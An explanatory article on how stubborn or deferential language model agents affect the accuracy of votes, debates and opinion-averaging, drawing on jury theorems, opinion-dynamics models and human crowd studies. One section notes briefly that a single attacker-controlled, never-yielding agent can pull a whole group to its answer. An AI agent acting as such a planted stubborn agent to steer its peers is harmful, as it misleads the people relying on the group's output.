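# How agent stubbornness shapes collective accuracy in interacting language model systems

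## What stubbornness and group accuracy mean in systems of language model agents

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model agent runs such a model in a loop. It reads a task, reasons in writing, takes an action such as a web search or a reply, reads the result and goes on. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by four parts: the model that does the reasoning, the tools it can call, a memory, and a rule that maps the history so far to the next action. *Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses the word more narrowly. It counts a model as an agent only if the model directs its own process, and says that a model that fills a fixed step in code belongs to a "workflow". Researchers who study groups of agents mostly ignore this distinction,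 and many of the agents in their experiments are model calls that answer a question, read other answers and answer again.

Developers combine agents to divide long jobs, save time and catch mistakes. When agents can read each other's answers, each one either keeps its own answer or moves towards a peer's. Stubbornness is an agent's tendency to keep its own answer, and deference is its tendency to move towards a peer's.

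Suppose three agents, A, B and C, vote on whether 1,001 is prime. A and B answer no. C answers yes and adds that the number has no small factors. After reading C's message, A switches to yes. Because 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, this turns a correct two-to-one vote into a wrong one. A has made a harmful flip, from correct to incorrect. Now suppose the number is 1,009, which is prime, and the agents have the same exchange. This time A's switch turns a wrong vote into a correct one, so it is a corrective flip. Apart from the number, the messages are identical in both cases, so A cannot tell which kind of flip it is making without testing some divisors itself.

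### Four ways of connecting agents

In the simplest arrangement, each agent answers alone and a counting rule picks the most frequent answer. Anthropic gives the example of using several prompts to judge whether content is inappropriate, with a vote threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms. No agent reads another's answer, so stubbornness cannot affect the result, which makes the plain vote a natural baseline. The systems that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested under the label "independent" only join the agents' outputs together, without a vote, so their results are weak evidence about voting.

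Multi-agent debate adds rounds of revision before a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formalises a version in which every agent first answers alone. In each later round, each agent receives the question again, along with its own and its neighbours' answers from the previous round, and writes a new answer. All agents revise at the same time, and the system takes a vote after the last round. An agent's neighbours may be the whole group or, in sparse versions, only a few of its members. Debate with zero rounds is a vote on the initial answers, and in most of the paper's tests the extra rounds did not reliably beat it.

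In a hub-and-spoke system, one agent, called the hub or orchestrator, assigns work to the others, collects their results and composes the output. The other agents do not communicate directly. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) illustrates the weakness of this design with a code review in which one agent finds a security flaw that is relevant to another agent's analysis of the architecture. The second agent learns of the flaw only if the hub notices the connection and passes the finding on. Critical details are often lost after several such handoffs. The hub's stubbornness therefore matters more than any other agent's, because a correct report that the hub discards cannot reach the output any other way.

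In a sequential pipeline, each agent works on the previous agent's output. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built one for financial analysis, with a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. Each agent after the researcher received only its predecessor's text and no source documents. The writer in such a pipeline has no answer of its own to defend, so it has to defer. An agent in a pipeline can be stubborn only if it can form a view that does not come from the text it receives.

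### Four behaviours under one name

In the strict sense, stubbornness is attachment to the first answer. This sense comes from a model of opinion change that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, which treats an opinion as a number and updates it every round:

$$y_i(t+1) = (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j(t) + \theta_i\,y_i(0)$$

The influence weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of attention that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, and each agent's weights sum to 1. The stubbornness $\theta_i$ is the weight that agent $i$ keeps on its initial opinion $y_i(0)$. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses this model, with $\theta = 0$ for an agent that is not at all stubborn and $\theta = 1$ for one that is totally stubborn.

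Inertia is attachment to the current answer, wherever that answer came from. The update rule in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the two apart. With $b$ for the current belief, $e$ for the signal from peers and $b_0$ for the belief at the start, it amounts to

$$b' = b + \eta\,(e-b) + a\,(b_0-b)$$

where $\eta$ sets the pull of the peers and $a$ the pull back to the starting point. The remaining weight, $1-\eta-a$, stays on the current belief, and that remainder is the inertia.

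A fully stubborn agent, called a zealot in part of the literature, has $\theta = 1$. It influences other agents but never changes its own opinion. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) includes such agents in its simulations, and their opinion stays at +2 in every round whatever their neighbours write.

The fourth behaviour is a pull towards a belief that training has fixed in the model. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) assigned agents opinions on climate change, vaccines and gun control and let them exchange posts. The agents drifted towards a shared position that depended on the model and the topic. In the fitted equations, the weight on an agent's assigned first opinion never exceeded 0.04, while the weight on the shared position ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. Probine and colleagues caution that the shared-position term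 may also absorb effects of the prompts and of how they measured opinions. Such an agent can look stubborn because its peers do not persuade it, but it gives up its own first answer quite readily.

To see how much these behaviours differ, suppose an agent starts by giving a claim a probability of 0.2 while its peers stay at 0.9 throughout. In the first three rows, the agent gives half its weight to the peers, and the rows differ in where the other half goes.

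| The rest of the agent's weight | After round 1 | After round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on its first answer (θ = 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Half on its current answer (inertia) | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.9 |
| Half on a trained belief of 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| All on its first answer (θ = 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Inertia only delays the agent's move to the others' answer, whereas attachment to its first answer leaves a permanent gap. Both give the same number after one round, so an experiment with a single exchange cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing attachment from a trained belief requires a different starting point. An agent that began at 0.8 would settle at 0.85 if it were attached to its first answer, but still at 0.65 if it were influenced by a trained belief.

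All four are behaviours, and none implies that the agent is right. An agent with $\theta = 0.9$ could be correctly insisting that 1,001 is not prime, or wrongly insisting the same of 1,009. Whether more accurate models also tend to be more stubborn has to be measured.

### Measuring agents and groups

Solo accuracy, written $p$, is the chance that an agent answers correctly before it interacts with its peers. Average individual accuracy is the mean accuracy of a group's members, measured before or after they interact. Group accuracy is the chance that the system's final output is correct, whether that output comes from a vote, a consensus, a hub or the last agent in a chain.

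A claim that a group "improves accuracy" needs a baseline, and the conclusion can depend on whether that baseline is the group's average member or its best one. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, chose the best five-model team on half of their questions and tested it on the other half. The team's majority vote scored 83.2%, about 22 points above its members' average of 61.0% but 3.6 points below the 86.8% that its strongest member scored alone.

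Two further measures describe how an individual agent responds to its peers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had each model answer alone, sorted its answers into right and wrong, and then asked again after telling it that several peers agreed on a different answer. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers assert a wrong one. Receptivity is how often a model that was wrong adopts the correct answer its peers assert. Conformity means switching to the peers' answer, right or wrong. Low Resistance is common, with a unanimous wrong group overturning 22.8% of correct answers on a broad knowledge test, averaged over 23 models. But high Resistance alone doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that never changes its answer has perfect Resistance and zero Receptivity.

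### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking several agents at all dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet studied majority decisions. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, and the voters' errors are independent. For an odd number of voters $N$, the majority is right with probability

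$$P_N = \sum_{k>N/2}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

If five agents each have a solo accuracy of 0.6, exactly three of them are right with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, exactly four with probability 0.259, and all five with probability 0.078. The majority is right in each of these cases, so group accuracy is the sum, 0.683. With 25 such agents it is about 0.85, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. When solo accuracy is below 0.5, adding agents lowers group accuracy. Five agents with a solo accuracy of 0.4 have a group accuracy of only 0.317, and larger groups do worse.

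Voting can work with less accurate agents when a question has more than two options. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough group of independent agents will almost surely choose correctly as long as each agent is more likely to give the correct answer than any other, even if the probability of the correct answer is well under one half.

### Why correlated errors shrink the gain

Independence is the assumption that language model agents violate most. Write $\rho$ for the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Fortuna and Bertalanič borrow a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent agents that a team of $N$ is worth:

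$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.5 a team of any size is equivalent to at most two independent agents. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows the same limit in the variance of the share of correct votes, which falls towards $p(1-p)\rho$ but not below it. When the correlation reaches 1, a vote counts the same answer $N$ times, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the gain from voting then vanishes.

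Suppose that in Condorcet's example all five agents give the same answer on 80% of questions, which is right with probability 0.6, and answer independently on the rest. The correlation is then 0.8, and group accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.683 = 0.617. The group's gain over a single agent is less than two points, compared with more than eight when the agents always answer independently.

Copies of one model can reach such correlations without communicating, because the same questions are hard for all of them. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time on half of a set of yes/no questions and 40% of the time on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 60%. A majority vote of five copies is right on 94% of the easy half and 32% of the hard half, or 63% overall. A very large team gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so its accuracy is about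 50%, lower than that of a single copy.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured correlations of 0.64 to 0.93 between copies of the same model in 13 openly available models, so five copies were equivalent to between 1.06 and 1.40 independent agents. Increasing the number of voting copies from two to 30 raised accuracy, averaged over the models, by at most 1.3 points on any of five benchmarks. Choi and colleagues found a larger gain with Qwen2.5-7B, whose average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 72.1% for a single copy to 76.9% for a vote of five. About half of that gain came from arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 81% to 99%, while on professional medicine the vote added less than a point. This is probably because arithmetic slips produce many different wrong answers and gaps in medical knowledge do not. The gain also depends on how a model is run. Most models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's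 tests gave the answer before any explanation, and the two that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a vote of 30.

Mixing models from different developers makes their errors less correlated, but not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for 15 models. At least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal skill probably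 also contributed to the shortfall, since a majority vote counts weak and strong models equally.

Deference also corrects fewer errors when agents share them. When an agent and its peers are wrong in the same way, Receptivity does not help, because no agent in the group gives the correct answer.

### When holding firm helps

Interaction can correlate the answers of agents that were independent. Suppose four of the five independent agents with solo accuracy 0.6 drop their own answers and copy the fifth. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but group accuracy falls from 0.683 to 0.6. Now suppose the fifth agent has a solo accuracy of 0.9. The majority is right with probability 0.786 if all five hold firm and 0.9 if the other four copy the strong agent, so stubbornness lowers group accuracy. In these examples, whether holding firm helps or hurts the group depends on the reliability of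 the agent that the others would copy.

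## How partly stubborn agents change a group's average

The agents in the examples above either adopted a peer's answer or kept their own. Many agents instead move part of the way toward a peer's answer, and statisticians, sociologists and economists have modeled how these partial moves combine. In these models, an opinion is a number, such as a probability or an estimated quantity, and the group's answer is the average of its members' opinions.

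### Averaging without stubbornness

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest of these models in 1974. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

$$x(t+1) = W\,x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the list of all opinions in round $t$, and $W$ is a table with one row per agent. Row $i$ holds agent $i$'s influence weights, which sum to 1. An agent may give some weight to its own current opinion, but this is inertia, not stubbornness.

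Suppose agent A is a hub that divides its attention equally among itself, B and C, while B and C each give half their attention to A and half to themselves. They start at 10, 20 and 60. After one round they stand at 30, 15 and 35, and after many rounds all three agree on 27.1. Agreement of this kind follows whenever influence can travel from every agent to every other and at least one agent gives itself some weight. The value they agree on is a weighted mean of the first opinions, with weights $z_i$ that sum to 1 and satisfy

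$$z_i = \sum_j z_j\,w_{ji}$$

An agent's influence $z_i$ is thus the attention it receives, weighted by each listener's own influence. As *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) puts it, "influence comes from being listened to". In the example, A has an influence of 3/7 and B and C have 2/7 each, so the consensus is 27.1 rather than the plain average of 30. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) gives a shortcut for groups in which every agent divides its attention equally among its links, because influence is then proportional to the number of links. Counting each agent's link to itself, A has three links and B and C have two each.

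### When a large crowd becomes accurate

Suppose each agent's first opinion is the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. According to *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013), the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson found in 2010 that the consensus of a growing group approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent falls to zero.

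If every agent has error variance $\sigma^2$, the consensus has error variance $\sigma^2\sum_i z_i^2$. The sum lies between $z_{\max}^2$ and $z_{\max}$, where $z_{\max}$ is the largest influence, so it approaches zero exactly when $z_{\max}$ does.

The hub group fails the test because the hub's influence never drops below one third. With $n$ agents, the hub has $n$ links and every other agent has two, so the hub's influence is $n/(3n-2)$. The error variance of the consensus therefore never drops below one ninth of a single agent's, however many agents join. The variance also stays above a fixed level if each newcomer gives a fixed fraction of its weight to one particular agent. The exception is when the dominant agent's own error also shrinks towards zero. To guard against dominant agents, *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) suggests capping the number of neighbours any agent can have.

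Golub and Jackson's condition concerns the long run, but accuracy can differ after a short exchange. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) therefore treats accuracy after one round, or after a few, as separate properties. In a large hub group, the hub's first opinion makes up about half of the group's average after one round, compared with a third in the long run, so stopping after that round leaves an error variance of about a quarter of a single agent's instead of a ninth. *Networks* (2016) notes that when individuals mostly attend to others like themselves, opinions may converge quickly within each cluster but slowly between clusters. A debate of two or three rounds could therefore end before the clusters have learned much from each other.

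### Adding stubbornness

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which appeared above one agent at a time, adds a pull towards the first opinion. For the whole group it reads

$$x(t+1) = (I-\Theta)\,W\,x(t) + \Theta\,x(0)$$

where $\Theta$ is a table with each agent's stubbornness $\theta_i$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $I$ is the same table with ones on the diagonal. Opinions settle when another round changes nothing. Setting $x(t+1)$ and $x(t)$ equal and solving gives

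$$x(\infty) = \big(I-(I-\Theta)W\big)^{-1}\,\Theta\,x(0)$$

The superscript $-1$ denotes a matrix inverse, the counterpart of division. This limit exists if influence can travel between any two agents and at least one agent is somewhat stubborn.

The inverse can be understood by following a token that starts at agent $i$ and moves randomly between agents. At each agent $k$ it reaches, the token stops with probability $\theta_k$. Otherwise it moves to an agent that $k$ attends to, chosen with probabilities equal to $k$'s influence weights. The probability that the token stops at agent $j$ is the share of $i$'s settled opinion that comes from $j$. Many tokens stop at highly stubborn agents, including tokens that started elsewhere, and none stop at an agent with $\theta = 0$. Averaging $j$'s shares over all starting agents gives its share of the group's settled average, known in this literature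 as its social power.

### When stubbornness leaves the average alone

In a group where every agent is equally stubborn and receives as much attention in total as it gives, stubbornness has no effect on the average. Mathematicians call such a $W$ doubly stochastic, because its columns sum to 1 as well as its rows. Averaging the update rule over all agents, with $m(t)$ for the group's average in round $t$, gives

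$$m(t+1) = (1-\theta)\,m(t) + \theta\,m(0)$$

The average is $m(0)$ in round 0, so it stays $m(0)$ in every later round. $\theta$ only determines how much disagreement remains. If every agent gives all agents equal weight, each agent settles at $(1-\theta)\,m(0)+\theta\,x_i(0)$, and the gaps between opinions shrink to $\theta$ times their original size. Agents that start at 10, 20 and 60 settle at 20, 25 and 45 if $\theta = 0.5$ and at 28, 29 and 33 if $\theta = 0.1$. The average is 30 in both cases.

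The individual agents can still become more accurate. If the truth is 34 and $\theta = 0.5$, the mean squared error of the three agents falls from 483 to 133, while the squared error of their average stays at 16. By the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their opinions. Here both the individual error and the variance fall by 350. An experimenter would therefore find a large benefit from discussion when measuring average individual accuracy, but none when measuring the accuracy of the group's average.

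A majority vote can change even when the average does not. Suppose three agents give a claim probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, and each votes yes if its probability is above one half. They first vote two to one for yes. With $\theta = 0.5$ and equal attention, they settle at 0.475, 0.475 and 0.25 and vote no unanimously, although their average stays at 0.40.

### Stubbornness as voting weight

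When agents differ in stubbornness, the average moves. Suppose again that everyone attends equally to all, and write $m$ for the settled average. Agent $i$ settles at $(1-\theta_i)\,m+\theta_i\,x_i(0)$. Averaging this over the group and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{\sum_i \theta_i\,x_i(0)}{\sum_i \theta_i}$$

Once opinions settle, the group's average equals the mean of the agents' initial opinions, weighted by each agent's stubbornness. If one agent is twice as stubborn as another, its initial opinion counts twice as much.

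If agents are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$, the inverse of each agent's error variance. This is the standard rule for combining measurements of unequal precision. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) prove in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* that an influence process is optimal only if it allocates social power in these proportions. In a group with equal attention, the agents' stubbornness should therefore follow the same proportions.

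For example, three such agents could have error variances of 1, 1 and 4. The error variance of the group's settled average is the sum of the agents' error variances, each multiplied by the square of that agent's weight.

| Ratio of stubbornness (agents 1, 2, 3) | Weights in the average | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 4 : 4 : 1 (best) | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 0.44 |
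| 2 : 2 : 1 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 0.48 |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.50 |
| 8 : 1 : 1 | 4/5, 1/10, 1/10 | 0.69 |
| 1 : 1 : 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1.13 |

Rough calibration captures most of the gain. Making the two accurate agents twice as stubborn as the third lowers the variance to 0.48. If the least accurate agent is instead twice as stubborn as the others, the variance rises to 1.13, which is worse than using agent 1 or 2 alone. Giving one accurate agent too much weight also hurts accuracy, and weights of 8 : 1 : 1 do slightly worse than equal weights because the second accurate agent has too little influence.

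Tian and colleagues prove general versions of these patterns. Giving more power to less accurate agents always makes the group's average worse. Giving more power to more accurate agents improves the average if no agent's advantage in power exceeds its advantage in accuracy, measured by $1/\sigma^2$, but may not otherwise. If all agents are equally accurate, no unequal weighting is more accurate than the plain average. A group made of copies of one model would therefore gain little accuracy from making some copies more stubborn than others.

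The settled average depends only on the ratios of the agents' stubbornness, but the levels determine how quickly the group reaches it. With equal attention, each round closes a fraction of the remaining gap equal to the agents' mean stubbornness. Agents with $\theta$ of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 are 84% of the way to the best weighting after two rounds. Agents with 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02 are only 12% of the way, so their average is still close to the plain average. If one agent has $\theta = 0.01$ and the other two have $\theta = 0$, the whole group eventually settles on the first agent's opening answer, but after ten rounds its average has moved only about 3% of the way there.

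### Inertia and position in the network

Inertia also gives an agent more influence when its peers are changing their opinions too, because they move towards its opinion while it moves slowly towards theirs. If its peers never move, inertia only delays the agent. Tian and colleagues analyse DeGroot groups in which agents differ in the weight they give their own current opinion. If the weight agents give to others is evenly balanced across the group, an agent's influence is inversely proportional to the total weight it gives to others. For example, an agent that keeps 80% of its weight on itself has three times the influence of one that keeps 40%.

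An agent's position in the network can outweigh its stubbornness. Suppose two accurate agents, each with error variance 1, exchange opinions only with a hub whose error variance is 4, and the hub splits the attention it gives others equally between them. The hub is then twice as central as either agent. Making the hub twice as susceptible as the others only equalizes the three agents' weights in the group's average. The best result requires it to be eight times as susceptible. Tian and colleagues conclude that accurate agents should be both less susceptible and more central, and that in an unbalanced network lower susceptibility alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement.

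### Correlated errors and repeated discussions

In *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, Razaq and Altafini (2025) drop the assumption that agents' errors are independent. In one of their examples, two agents are exact copies of each other and a third is independent, and all three have an error variance of 1. The best weights are 1/4 for each copy and 1/2 for the independent agent. If everyone attends equally to all, the independent agent should therefore be twice as stubborn as either copy, although it is no more accurate. These weights reduce the variance of the group's error modestly, from 0.56 with equal weights to 0.50.

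In other cases no form of stubbornness helps. Two agents with error variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1 have an average with variance 1.25, and no weighting of the two beats the better agent alone. Razaq and Altafini also describe a pair with variances of 2 and 60 and a covariance of 10. Weights of 1.19 and −0.19 minimize the variance, at 0.48. The second agent tends to err in the same direction as the first but much further, so subtracting a little of its opinion cancels part of the first agent's error. Agents that only average cannot use negative weights, so the best they can do is ignore the second agent, which leaves a variance of 2.

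Correlated errors also weaken Golub and Jackson's guarantee. They keep the variance of an average above some minimum, as they do for a vote, no matter how evenly the agents share influence.

Repeated discussions magnify differences in stubbornness. Altafini and colleagues study sequences in which each discussion starts from the settled opinions of the last, a model they have also applied to the negotiations behind the 2015 Paris climate agreement. The agents become attached to their latest position instead of their original one, so disagreement gradually disappears. As Razaq and Altafini set out, each agent's share of the final consensus is proportional to

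$$z_i\,\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i}$$

where $z_i$ is its influence in the DeGroot model. As $\theta$ approaches 1 the fraction grows without limit, so a very stubborn agent gains far more from a series of discussions than from a single one.

A series of discussions can make a group's average less accurate even when the first discussion makes it more accurate. If the earlier agents with error variances of 1, 1 and 4 have stubbornness of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, one discussion lowers the variance of the group's average from 0.67 to 0.56. A long series raises it to 0.75, because the first agent's share of the outcome grows from 50% to 85%. Razaq and Altafini give a similar example, in which the variance falls from 1 to 0.74 after one discussion and then rises to 1.75, although their network includes an agent that gives negative weight to a peer.

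Votes between discussions can shift influence further. In the model of *Intransigence or compromise*, an agent that finds itself too far from the median refuses to move at all in the next discussion, whether or not it is right. The paper gives an example with five agents, four starting at 0 and one at 1, all with a stubbornness of 0.1. Without votes, they converge on 1/5, the plain average. With votes, they converge on 5/7, because the lone dissenter holds its position while the majority compromises.

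### Do accurate people revise less?

The value of stubbornness therefore depends on whether the stubborn agents are the accurate ones. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades, starting with the Delphi method, a RAND Corporation procedure in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary and can then revise. Tian and colleagues recount that in some Delphi experiments, the "holdouts" who kept their estimates were more accurate than both the "swingers" who changed them and the group as a whole.

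The best-known evidence against social influence comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each student estimated six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, five times each, and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and neither for the last two.

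When students saw each other's answers, their estimates converged strongly, and they became more confident even though the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The combined estimate did not get worse either, although the paper's title suggests that the crowd became less accurate. Because diversity fell while the group's error stayed the same, the diversity theorem implies that individual students were, on average, closer to the truth than before. The harm was that their close agreement and confidence gave outsiders a misleading impression of where the truth lay.

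Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, because a few enormous guesses pulled up the ordinary mean. For Switzerland's population density, the ordinary mean was 2,644 people per square kilometre and the geometric mean was 132, compared with a true figure of 184.

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed the same data and measured how far each student moved towards the group. The typical student gave the group's information a weight of 0.53, but many students hardly moved and many others moved almost all the way.

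The resisters, the students who hardly changed their estimates, were closer to the truth on four of the six questions. For the border, which is 734 km long, the whole crowd's geometric mean was 302 km, and the resisters' was 714 km on the study's main measure. For the number of assaults registered in a year, the crowd's estimate was 60% too low and the resisters' was roughly 30% too low. The study found no distinct group of resisters on the other two questions. It tested several ways of identifying resisters on a single small dataset, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain, but the resisters were more accurate on all four of those questions.

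The resisters were mostly different people from one question to the next, which suggests that they knew something about the particular question and were not just stubborn by temperament. Their resistance also provided information about accuracy that students' confidence ratings did not. Stated confidence explained about 3% of the variation in how far students moved, and selecting the most confident students did not improve the group's estimate.

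The resisters' advantage also had a different source from the one in the three-agent example, where every agent is right on average but some are noisier than others. Madirolas and de Polavieja tried a model of that kind, but it predicted the data poorly. A model with subgroups that had different biases fitted better, perhaps because some students pictured the border as a straight line, which would be about 288 km long, while others allowed for its bends. In that case, resistance helps by giving more weight to estimates from a better method, which can improve accuracy much more than weighting noisy but unbiased guesses.

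*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) tested the role of the network by randomly assigning people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. People made simple estimates, such as the number of gumballs in a jar, and the study compared each group's answers before and after revision. In the decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, and members of the control group revised without seeing anyone else's answer. Becker's 2018 dissertation of the same title, which includes this study, reports that influence can improve the average in decentralised networks, whereas in centralised networks the result depends on how accurate the central people are.

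The average would not have moved in a balanced network where everyone yielded equally. The improvement fits the finding that more accurate people resist influence more, which Tian and colleagues attribute to both this study and that of Madirolas and de Polavieja. Over 80% of participants revised in a way consistent with weighted averaging, so the models above describe these groups reasonably well. Whether language model agents revise in the same way needs to be tested separately.

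Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. A possible reason appears in the Zurich data, where the ordinary mean of the skewed guesses was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21% of cases. A group that followed one influential member would therefore often have done better than one that averaged everyone.

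## What happens when some agents never change their answer

A fully stubborn agent (θ = 1) is the limiting case in the averaging models above. It might be stubborn because an attacker controls it, its instructions forbid it to concede, or it has checked its answer against a reliable source.

### How one agent can carry the whole group

Suppose that one agent is fully stubborn and the others have no lasting attachment to their first answers (θ = 0). In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the token that moves randomly between agents can stop only at an agent with some stubbornness, so it keeps moving until it reaches the fully stubborn one. In a finite group, it eventually does if every agent attends to the stubborn agent directly or through others. The other agents then all settle on the stubborn agent's opinion. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies this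 result to language model agents and notes that the stubborn agent doesn't need to be competent or have a good reputation to have this influence.

The weight that ordinary agents give a stubborn agent affects only how quickly they move to its answer. Suppose five ordinary agents start by giving the right answer a probability of 0.9, and a sixth agent always gives it 0. If each ordinary agent gives the stubborn one a weight $w$ and splits the rest among the other ordinary agents, every round multiplies the probability by $1-w$. With $w = 0.2$ it falls to 0.72, 0.58 and then 0.46, so all five favour a wrong answer after three rounds. With $w = 0.01$ the same change takes 59 rounds, far more than developers normally run, and after ten rounds the agents still give the right answer a probability of 0.81.

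A little lasting attachment also prevents a complete takeover. If every ordinary agent has stubbornness $\theta$ and gives the stubborn agent weight $w$, the stubborn agent's share of each ordinary agent's settled opinion is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,w}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,w}$$

With $w = 0.01$, this share is 100% when $\theta = 0$, about 50% when $\theta = 0.01$ and 8% when $\theta = 0.1$. A belief fixed in training protects an agent in the same way. In the equations, the shared position that Probine and colleagues found acts like a second fully stubborn agent that everyone listens to.

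### When stubborn agents disagree

Two fully stubborn agents with different opinions prevent the rest from agreeing. Suppose five agents are arranged in a row. The agents at the two ends are stubborn and hold opinions of 0 and 1, while each of the three between them gives equal weight to its two neighbours' opinions. The three settle at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, because each one's final opinion must equal the average of its neighbours' opinions.

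*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) studies a version in which agents meet one at a time, at random, and move part of the way towards whomever they meet. The same values then describe only each agent's average opinion over time, because its actual opinion keeps moving towards one side and back again. A debate with random pairings could therefore give different answers depending on when the developer stops it.

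Acemoglu and colleagues also show that in a large network where influence spreads quickly and few links lead to stubborn agents, most ordinary agents have nearly the same average opinion over time, regardless of their position in the network. They may still disagree at any given moment because their opinions can fluctuate almost independently.

### Agents that copy instead of averaging

Many language model agents return a single answer without a probability. The voter model describes such agents. Each agent holds one of two answers, and at each step a random agent copies the answer of a random neighbour.

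Without stubborn agents, a finite group keeps copying until it is unanimous. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, the chance that the group settles on the right answer equals the share of agents that started with it. Suppose three of five agents start with the right answer. A majority vote at the start would be right, but copying until everyone agrees gives the right answer only 60% of the time. Averaged over many questions, group accuracy falls to the agents' solo accuracy, so the group loses all the accuracy that Condorcet's theorem says it would gain from majority voting.

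Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, add fully stubborn agents on both sides. Their result for a complete network, in which everyone can copy everyone, follows from counting switches. Let $n_R$ and $n_W$ be the numbers of ordinary agents with the right and the wrong answer, and $Z_R$ and $Z_W$ the numbers of fully stubborn agents. Switches to the right answer occur at a rate proportional to $n_W(n_R+Z_R)$, and switches to the wrong answer at a rate proportional to $n_R(n_W+Z_W)$. Both contain the term $n_R n_W$, so copying among ordinary agents cancels out on average. In the long run the ordinary agents split in the same ratio as the stubborn ones, and the expected share of the group with the right answer is

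$$\frac{Z_R}{Z_R+Z_W}$$

The formula does not depend on the size of the group or its first answers. In a group of 1,000 with two stubborn agents on the right side and one on the wrong side, the expected share eventually reaches two thirds, even if all 997 ordinary agents start out right. But as in the averaging model, this can take a very long time. Each round, in which every agent updates once on average, closes about 0.3% of the gap, so after ten rounds about 99% of the group would still be right.

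The share of agents giving the right answer fluctuates around its expected value. Mobilia and colleagues find that the size of these fluctuations depends on the number of stubborn agents and hardly at all on the size of the group. When both sides have equally many stubborn agents, the typical fluctuation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. With only one on each side, every split of the group is equally likely. In a large group with two stubborn agents on the right side and one on the wrong side, the expected share is two thirds, and a majority vote taken at a random time late in the run is right 75% of the time. With 20 and 10, the expected share is still two thirds, but the vote is right 97% of the time.

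The pattern changes again if the stubborn agents influence only part of the group, or all of it weakly. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, reports that when zealotry is low, the group's split of opinion tends to be near one of two opposite values. Above a critical level of zealotry, it tends to be near a single value.

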